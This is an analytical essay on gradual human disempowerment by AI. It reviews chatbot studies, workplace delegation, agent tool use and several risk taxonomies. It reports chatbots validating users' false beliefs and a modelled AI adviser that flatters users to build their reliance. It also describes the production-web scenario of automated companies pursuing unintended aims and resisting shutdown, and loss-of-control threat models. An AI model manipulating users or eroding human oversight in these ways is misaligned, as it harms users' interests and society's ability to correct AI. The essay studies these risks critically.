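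*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents as events, and says one use of incident reports is to improve AI systems so that past harms don't happen again. This works well for car crashes, which recur. One industry's loss of influence could still serve as a warning to the next. But a permanent, worldwide loss could happen only once, and Bostrom treats existential risks separately partly because trial and error doesn't work for them.

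Governments already track slow changes without relying on reports of individual events. They measure unemployment through regular household surveys, for example. An official could similarly count the purchasing decisions humans make each year, without having to identify a malfunction or a culprit, or settle whether a decline was structural.

A smaller fault of the scheme is that it leaves out timing. A nuclear crisis and gradual disempowerment are both structural risks, but a government would prepare for the first by setting up secure communications between leaders, and for the second by measuring it regularly and limiting delegation to AI early. Officials could keep all three headings and also ask whether each risk would arrive suddenly and whether people could recover from it.

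A yearly count could still mislead the officials if they compared each result only with the previous year's. If the share of decisions made by people fell from 100% by two percentage points a year, no single report would look alarming, but after 35 years the share would be 30%. The officials would need to compare every result with a fixed starting year and decide in advance how low the share could go before they acted.

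## What studies of AI use show about small losses of influence

Researchers have so far studied such things as how people use chatbots, how jobs change in large companies and which software tools developers give to AI systems. Their results bear on two claims that the gradual disempowerment scenario needs, namely that a single delegation to AI usually looks harmless and that many delegations add up to a loss of influence. A yearly count of who makes an industry's decisions would test the scenario fairly directly, but researchers have not yet made one.

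### Disempowerment in a single conversation

The most detailed evidence about individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude the paper studies, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To look for disempowerment in a single transcript, the researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or press them to put economic growth above wildlife when that isn't what they believe. They could also submit a public comment, drafted by the chatbot, that misstates their position.

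The definition covers how well people see and act within their situation, but not how much power they have in it. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see clearly or act on their values. For example, a traveller who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars doesn't meet the definition. Deferring to an AI system doesn't automatically count either.

By this definition, the managers who handed their purchasing to AI would not be disempowered, because they understood the facts, wanted lower costs and got them. The study therefore measures a different loss from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, and its authors accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind they measured.

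The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical requests, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript seldom shows someone's real values, most ratings describe the *potential* for disempowerment. For actions, a mild case might be a user asking whether to send a message now, and a severe one might be a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

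Anthropic published the rates for each level:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The bottom row is the closest to delegation. By these rates, among conversations with any potential to distort actions, that potential was mild in about 70% and severe in fewer than 1%, as one would expect if people mostly hand over small things. There could still be many severe cases, since a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

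The boundaries between levels are blurry. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

The rates also varied by topic. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was lowest, at under 1%, for software development, which was the most common topic and made up about 40% of all conversations. That low rate probably reflects the study's definition of disempowerment as much as the risk, because a programmer who asks for working code and gets it has acted on their values.

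### Whether users minded

Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion at above-average rates, which suggests that handing over a judgement usually feels fine at the time. Some users changed their minds later. The researchers looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted for a partner or relative and came back to say "it wasn't me". Approval of conversations with such signs was below average when the distortion concerned actions or value judgements, but above average when it concerned beliefs. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

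In the December sample, about 720 conversations showed signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted, and about 270 showed signs that their actions had been. Those figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell it. The researchers found no actual distortions of value judgements in that sample, but they could detect one only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

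Many of the worst cases are poor examples of cumulative harm, because each was plainly harmful by itself. Some users ended relationships or lost money after Claude agreed that people were conspiring against them. The mild cases are better examples, but the study provides much less evidence about their consequences, because it looked for actual distortions only where the potential was moderate or severe.

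### Whether the cases add up

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so to track changes, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the releases probably don't fully explain it.

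Personal topics became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would have made disempowering conversations a larger share of the feedback. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell towards the end of the period.

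A rising rate doesn't show that losses are accumulating for any individual, because the increase could come from new users. Losses could also accumulate at a constant rate. At the average rate, someone who had five conversations a day would have about 39 a year with mild potential to distort their actions. But it's also possible that a few people had hundreds of these conversations and many had none. The study can't distinguish these cases because it examined each conversation separately.

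The study did find that conversations with potential to distort beliefs usually escalated, as users built on each confirmation they received. Most conversations with potential to distort actions or value judgements stayed at the same level. The authors suggest that repeated distortions also compound over a person's life, because people who act on a false belief end up in circumstances that reflect it. They compare this to someone gradually losing themselves in a relationship, but they have no data that follow a person long enough to check.

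The link they draw to the rest of society is even more speculative. They expect people to compete with human-AI teams before competing with AI alone. If the teams' work systematically misrepresents human values but still outcompetes the work of people without AI, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

The study supports one part of this, since some users sent messages they later disowned. But those messages mostly concerned private life, and the study doesn't examine whether such teams outcompete anyone. It also doesn't show that the distortions point in the same direction. If Claude pushed one user to leave a partner and another to stay, both might regret it without any effect on the culture as a whole. The results also come from a single product, and according to the study, other chatbots with different users and personalities would probably produce different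 rates.

### An adviser that people stop checking

A mathematical model can follow one relationship for as long as its author likes. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August 2026, Adam Oberman of McGill University models an AI adviser that can only talk. In each round the user either does what the adviser suggests or does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's influence, ε, is the chance that the user follows the advice, and it changes from round to round:

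next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η is how much a message builds the user's reliance, and δ is how quickly that reliance fades. The adviser tries to maximize the user's approval over time, and a user who relies on it more approves of it more. It can give the most helpful answer, which doesn't build reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does, for instance by flattering the user.

In Oberman's numerical example, reliance starts at zero and never fades. A flattering answer loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval now. It also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units in every later round, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the adviser's memory of the user is wiped after 15 rounds, the later gains from flattery in the first round are worth about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. If the memory is wiped after 16 rounds, they are worth about 0.102, so the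 adviser gains overall by flattering.

If nobody ever wiped the memory, the model's formulas imply that the adviser would flatter for 64 rounds and then stop. By then the user would be following its advice about 47% of the time, though no single message would have raised their reliance by more than one percentage point. In the example, the user values a difficult task and the adviser recommends an easy alternative, so the user would lose about 47% of what they could have achieved alone.

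This is the clearest demonstration that small steps can add up even when each one passes inspection. In the model, no message can move the user's behaviour by more than the adviser's current influence, so a tester who checks for larger shifts will never find one.

Two safeguards work better. A fixed limit on the adviser's influence restricts how much control the user can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes the effects of decisions the user has already made on the adviser's recommendation.

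Whether the steps add up depends heavily on how fast reliance fades. If it faded by 4% a round, even constant flattery would never push reliance above 20%. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real chatbot, so the model shows that a loss can accumulate under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are. The loss could be smaller than modeled because some people use advice to form their own plans. The model also leaves out skills that decay through disuse and changes in what people want, either of which could make the loss worse.

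Evidence for the adviser's incentive is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* tested its preference model, which scores answers for training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The researchers generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and chose the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model therefore favoured such answers less than users' own ratings would suggest. But the test scored single answers, while the adviser in Oberman's model gains from flattery only over many rounds.

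Oberman calls the guarantee a limit provides "per-relationship, not systemic". A limit works because the adviser can't change it, but the people who would set limits for a whole society also use AI. If they came to rely on AI advice about where to set them, the limits would no longer be independent of AI.

### People who supervise AI at work

Companies delegate to AI more deliberately than people do in personal chats, and their delegation matters more to the economic part of gradual disempowerment. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT working group that studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Press coverage, such as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), later discussed the study alongside *Gradual Disempowerment*.

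Workers mainly shifted from doing tasks to supervising them. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, an AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI to help assemble the documents that regulators need before they approve a medicine, work that had required tracking down experts across the company. Experienced staff still had to judge whether the result was right. The researchers saw no significant layoffs linked to these uses, and in most companies the changes were gradual.

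This supports the claim that handing a single task to AI looks harmless. Doctors had been spending their evenings on paperwork, and few people would object to a tool that helped them finish sooner. It is less clear whether anyone lost influence, since a doctor who edits a draft can still change every word.

How much control that doctor keeps depends on how carefully they read. In an August 2026 position paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people who must repeatedly approve an AI system's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. In the purchasing industry, an official who counted every order with a human signature as a human decision would miss this, because the share of human decisions could stay at 100% while buyers approved whatever the software proposed.

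Armstrong and Shah also found evidence that companies have a choice in how they use AI. One large insurer considered more than 300 proposed uses of AI in 2023 and selected about 30. A technology company let a language model sort customers' messages but sent the replies with older software, because it couldn't predict what the model would write. Managers in similar companies made different decisions, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that management has a large effect on what happens to jobs.

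Other findings fit the competitive account better. Many of the companies had led their industries for decades and experimented quickly because they feared that newcomers with AI would overtake them. Companies also delegated some work without deciding to, when suppliers added AI features to software the companies already used.

Because of its design, the study is weak evidence about whether small losses of influence accumulate. The researchers mostly interviewed managers at large established companies in the first three years after ChatGPT appeared. They note that a transformation might come from new companies that organise work completely differently. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of displacement, which a study of established companies could miss until those companies began to shrink.

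An effect might appear in hiring before it appears in layoffs. The companies' use of AI coding tools coincided with slower hiring of junior software engineers, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the tools had reduced the need for junior engineers or employers only expected that they would. Either way, firms that hire fewer juniors may later have fewer experienced engineers to check what AI produces.

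### More tools for acting

Researchers can also track what people equip AI systems to do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools for AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A tool lets an agent do more than write text, such as search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Developers published these tools between November 2024 and February 2026 in a common format called the Model Context Protocol.

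Stein sorted the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something. Over the 16 months, the third group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of being made with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Code was involved in most of these. The number of packages that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 over the same period, though about 90% of all downloads were still for software development and other computing work.

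People were evidently preparing AI to act for them far more than they had a year earlier. But the 65% is a share of the tools agents use, not of the decisions people used to make. An agent that edits a file may be following a person's exact instructions, or doing work that nobody would otherwise have done. Stein also had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool. The signs of AI help include even a passing mention of an AI coding tool in a project's records, so they don't show who decided what to build.

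Stein describes the structural risks of AI agents as "mostly theoretical" and says they have not yet materialised. This remark is part of the background discussion, and the study doesn't measure risks directly. The risks include agents crowding people out of websites and phone lines, and many agents withdrawing money from banks at once. Mass withdrawals would be sudden, so an observer could say they had not happened yet, but crowding out could be gradual, which makes it harder to say when it has begun. Later in the study, Stein says that some structural changes may already be visible in the job market for junior software developers.

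Download records could still give an early warning, because developers often try a tool months before it reaches the public. An unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic added its own version in April 2025, followed by OpenAI in August. But the records are becoming less informative. General tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and they could be used for almost anything, whereas a tool made for sending payments has an obvious purpose. Stein adds that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools, so this kind of delegation could become harder to track as it spreads.

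## How other classifications place the scenario

Officials who can't count delegation directly will depend more on risk categories to decide what to look for. The accident, misuse and structure scheme is only one way to sort risks. Google DeepMind divides risks into four areas and places gradual disempowerment among the structural risks, while Bostrom and Kasirzadeh sort catastrophes by how they unfold over time. Other researchers sort by who is accountable, by where a harm comes from or by several features at once, and they place the scenario in quite different categories.

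### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms that AI causes across a whole society. They use a decision tree, a method they adapted from safety engineers, who try to cover every possible failure with a series of yes-or-no questions. Critch and Russell's questions are about the people who created the technology:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
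| Is one unified group, such as a company, mainly accountable for creating it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

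If every answer is yes, the harm is Type 6, weaponisation by a state. The tree covers every harm of this size, but Critch and Russell point out that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also leave none out. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

Gradual disempowerment mostly belongs under Type 1 in Critch and Russell's classification. Their main story for that type is the production web, a group of automated companies that trade with one another, which Kulveit and colleagues identify with their own scenario. The 2023 story adds detail to Critch's 2021 version. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on, and life improves in almost every country. The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market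 share and status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Board members gradually become unsure whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs. People then have to decide when and how to shut the companies down. In the best case, the shutdown brings decades of hardship and possibly famine.

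In Critch and Russell's analysis, people can't agree on when to slow down, and the companies stop needing them even as customers, so the companies have no commercial reason to protect them.

Under the three-way scheme, the end of this story could be an accident, because the companies pursue aims that nobody intended. In the decision tree, the story falls under Type 1 because no single group built the production web, and this classification is made before intentions are considered.

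The classification therefore depends on how many companies supply the technology. If one company sold purchasing software to all 95 firms, it would be a unified creator, so the loss of human influence would no longer be Type 1. The loss would be Type 2 if the company had not expected its product to spread so far, Type 3 if it had expected to change the industry safely, and Type 4 if it had foreseen the loss and sold the software anyway.

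If five companies each supplied 19 firms, no single group would be mainly accountable, so the same loss would again be Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". That label would be misleading, because each supplier could restore 19 percentage points of human decisions by making its software wait for a person's approval, at least until its customers switched to a rival.

The tree also separates similar stories. In one of Critch and Russell's Type 3 stories, a company sells software that helps governments negotiate. The software learns from how much people use it, so it settles small disputes while making the agreements between governments ever more complicated. Eventually the governments can't run their foreign affairs without it, and trade declines and wars become more frequent. States gradually lose control, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the story is Type 3 because a single company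 built the software.

The tree is more helpful on remedies. Critch and Russell compare Type 1 harms to lead in food, where the amount in any one meal is too small to notice but the damage to mental health builds up. Governments deal with this by testing food and setting rules for everyone who sells it. Critch and Russell want similar regulation of algorithms, and at least one institution to oversee what they call "the algorithmic economy". Among other things, the institution would assess whether humanity could still shut that economy down or redirect it.

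They suggest that heavy use of computing power could trigger such oversight. This trigger might cover the developer of a powerful new model, but 95 firms running ordinary purchasing software might never use enough to reach the threshold. An overseer would also need to know how many decisions people still made.

### Malfunctions and systemic risks

Governments that want a summary of the evidence on AI risks can turn to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It has three headings, which roughly match misuse, accident and structure:

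- **Malicious use:** criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable AI systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which result from the widespread use of AI across society.

Loss of control and loss of human autonomy therefore fall under different headings. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. The purchasing software has no such tendency and would not prevent any firm from going back to human buyers.

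A footnote limits the section on loss of control to the "active" kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine control. In the "passive" kind, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important work that they lose control without any resistance from the AI. According to the footnote, the section on human autonomy partly discusses similar scenarios.

But that section is mostly about individuals. It defines autonomy roughly as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. One study it cites found that after three months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both results matter for gradual disempowerment, because people who have lost a skill or stopped checking an AI's work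 will find it harder to take a task back. Neither result shows what happens to an economy or a state when millions of people have done so.

Bengio and colleagues raise that question only when they discuss gaps in the evidence. They say that harm to individuals' autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until it crossed a threshold and affected society more broadly. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods for measuring them.

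Other parts of the scenario are spread across the report. Job losses have their own section under systemic risks. Manipulation, which could weaken people's influence over culture, comes under malicious use, even though Kulveit and colleagues think culture could drift without a manipulator. No section covers what a state might do once it no longer needed its citizens' work. The writing group probably knew the idea, since it included Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the report limits itself to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a slow loss of influence could come from ordinary software.

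The division affects which remedies a reader finds. For loss of control, the report discusses ways to detect misalignment and monitor AI systems' reasoning. For human autonomy, it suggests teaching people to use AI well and running "reliance drills", which test whether employees trust AI too much. None of these measures would change the $198,000 a year that a purchasing firm gains by delegating. The section on jobs comes closer to addressing that incentive, because it mentions slowing the deployment of AI to give workers time to adapt.

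### Entity, intent and timing

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have tried to bring such schemes together. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collect risks from other people's classifications into one database, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort the risks in two ways. One is by cause, using three factors:

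- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after developers deploy the AI system.

Each factor also has an "other" option, for risks that fit neither answer or whose original description is ambiguous. Timing here means a stage in the life of an AI system, so it doesn't distinguish a sudden harm from a slow one.

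The other way of sorting risks is by the kind of harm, with 24 entries in seven domains. One entry, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI, as well as AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Slattery and colleagues mention organisations that hand over control to cut costs or stay competitive, and warn that many such choices together could displace workers and leave people feeling helpless. About a third of the documents include this kind of risk.

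This entry has a much less definite cause than most. The table compares it with the entry for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation:

| | Loss of human agency | Fraud and scams |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cause it | 26% | 81% |
| AI causes it | 24% | 6% |
| Other or unclear cause | 50% | 13% |
| Intentional | 13% | 82% |
| Unintentional | 39% | 1% |
| Other or unclear intent | 48% | 17% |

These figures describe how authors write about risks, not how harm arises. A 50% share for "other" is what one would expect if people often lose agency through the interaction of many people and AI systems. But "other" also includes descriptions that name no cause, so the figure could partly reflect vague writing. Slattery and colleagues note that existing classifications rarely explain how such interactions produce harm. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would code the risks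 the same way.

The purchasing industry is one example that is hard to code. A coder would probably choose "human" as the entity, because the managers decided to delegate. But the repository defines intent by whether the outcome was expected, so the industry-wide loss would be unintentional for the first firm, which didn't expect it, and intentional for the ninety-fifth, which did.

The repository is least helpful for risks that it doesn't clearly attribute to either humans or AI systems. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems' actions through technical standards. They don't suggest an approach for the "other" category, which covers half of the descriptions of lost agency.

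Similar scenarios can also appear under different entries. Critch and Russell's production web scenario leaves humanity unable to control its own economy, but none of the risks from their taxonomy appears under loss of human agency. Their paper appears under competitive dynamics and governance failure, among others. A 2025 paper by Chin does appear under loss of human agency. It is probably Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which describes a gradual loss of control and proposes an alternative to fixed categories.

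### Seven dimensions

Chin compares the problem to psychiatric diagnosis, where some researchers describe patients by their scores on several traits as well as by naming a disorder. Similarly, Chin describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions and lists remedies for the possible values of each dimension. The value "variable" means the dimension isn't especially relevant to that risk.

The profile for gradual loss of control appears twice in the paper, and the two versions differ on competency and order:

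| Dimension | What it distinguishes | In the text | In the summary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintended harm | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Variable | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Multi-agent | Multi-agent |
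| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Non-linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or to outsiders too | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Direct effects or knock-on effects | Variable | First-order |

The disagreement about order could affect which remedies a reader considers. Chin's example of a second-order effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment. Much of gradual disempowerment works this way, since people lose their jobs first and their influence over the state later. For second-order effects, Chin recommends ways of evaluating AI in real-world use. Someone who relied on the summary table would see only "first-order" and might leave out these evaluations, although they are one of the few remedies that could detect a slow loss of influence.

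The label "internalised", on which the two versions agree, is also doubtful. Chin uses the word for harm that falls mainly on the people directly involved in an activity. This could be right if nearly everyone took part in an economy run by AI, but in the purchasing industry, the firms save money while towns that never bought the software lose their leverage over polluting suppliers. For harm to outsiders, Chin recommends assessing the impact of algorithms and using mechanism design, which means designing rules that give people better incentives. The $200,000 tax on delegation is such a rule, so wrongly classifying the harm as internalised could mean overlooking one of the most suitable remedies.

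The rest of the profile is more helpful. It accurately describes the loss as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, which leads to useful advice, such as mapping how the agents interact.

### An event and a precedent

Chin also models each risk as a path from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is "AI displaces human labour", and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. This path follows the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

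Just before this, Chin writes that gradual loss of control doesn't come from one agent causing "a single defining event". The two statements are compatible only because the paper defines an event to include any change in a set of circumstances, which could cover decades of job losses. But an official can't tell when to act from an event that lasts for decades. Chin is more open about this problem when discussing environmental risk, saying that the harm builds up continuously and no single event triggers it. The same is true of the purchasing industry.

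In the model, most of the remedies come after the hazard, because society largely wants capable AI. Chin recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's social and economic needs are met. Meeting those needs could prevent absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

The historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the main US share indices plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Investigators found that one large order to sell futures contracts, followed by selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, had set off the crash. Critch and Russell use it as an example of diffuse responsibility.

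The crash is good evidence that algorithms from many companies can together cause damage that none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment, because everyone noticed the fall and the market recovered the same day. The crash more closely resembles Kasirzadeh's scenario, which also ends in a sudden shock.

Chin does note that the market collapsed in minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. That move is a closer parallel than the crash to the slower scenario in the purchasing industry, and it would have changed who made trading decisions even without a crash.

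Chin's precedent for environmental risk fits gradual disempowerment better. Refrigerators and air conditioners worked as their makers intended while the chemicals in them damaged the ozone layer. Research revealed the problem, not a crash. Scientists proposed in 1974 that these chemicals might be destroying ozone, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. Someone would also have to discover a loss of human influence, but they would have no chemical to measure.

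### Where each scheme puts it

| Classification | What it sorts by | Where most of the scenario goes | Where other parts go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Types 2 to 4, if one company built the technology |
| Bengio and colleagues | Where the harm comes from | Systemic risks, partly under human autonomy and partly under the labour market | Malfunctions, if AI resists control; malicious use, if someone manipulates people |
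| Slattery and colleagues | Entity, intent and timing, and the kind of harm | Loss of human agency, often with an "other" cause | Separate entries for concentrated power, inequality and competition |
| Chin | Seven dimensions | Unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear | A profile like that of a biological attack, if a government uses AI surveillance to remove people's autonomy |

All four have somewhere to put a slow loss with no culprit, but each also divides the scenario.

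### A new category, several labels or dimensions

Researchers could give gradual disempowerment its own category. The main benefit would be that someone would have to study it. The *International AI Safety Report* has no section on passive loss of control, so it did not have to review the evidence for that risk in full. A government that listed the risk separately could put one official in charge of it.

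But a separate category wouldn't show who caused the loss or how to prevent it. The MIT repository already has an entry for loss of human agency, and half of the risks in that entry have no clear human or AI cause. A category defined by its outcome would also overlap with the existing ones. For example, a president who cancelled an election after automating the army would fall under both the new category and misuse.

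Giving the scenario several labels works better for assigning responsibility, as long as each label applies to a particular contributor. In the purchasing industry, officials could use "structural" for the firms' incentives, "misuse" for the software company's lobbying, which stricter rules might prevent, and "accident" for any software fault that engineers could repair. If they applied all three labels to the whole loss, they would learn only that it had many causes.

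This approach needs a lot of information, because officials would have to find out who supplied the software, who lobbied and what each of them knew. It also requires discipline from the people classifying the risks. Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks span several domains, but their coders still put each one in the single most relevant category.

Dimensions are more useful for finding remedies, because the answer on each dimension can lead to a different measure. An official who knew only that the purchasing industry's loss was structural might propose a tax right away. One who also knew that it was multi-agent might first check whose software the firms used and find that five suppliers served all 95 of them. Persuading five companies to require human approval could be easier than taxing a whole industry, though a new supplier could undercut them.

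Chin's seven dimensions do less to assign responsibility. Entity comes closest, but Chin marks it as variable for gradual loss of control. None of the seven covers whether people could undo the harm, though Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers this when selecting risks. Reversibility is more important for gradual disempowerment than most of the seven dimensions, because a loss of influence that people can easily reverse is much less serious.

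A government would probably do best to label each contributor separately, then ask whether people could still reverse the overall loss and whether it falls on outsiders. In the purchasing industry, officials would know from the labels to look at the firms, the suppliers and the lobbyist. They would learn from the answers how soon to act and whether the firms had any reason of their own to stop.

Even then, nobody would be responsible for the combined effect, because each company would answer only for its own part. Critch and Russell's proposed overseer would fill that gap, because it would have to judge whether people could still redirect the economy, regardless of who had caused the problem.
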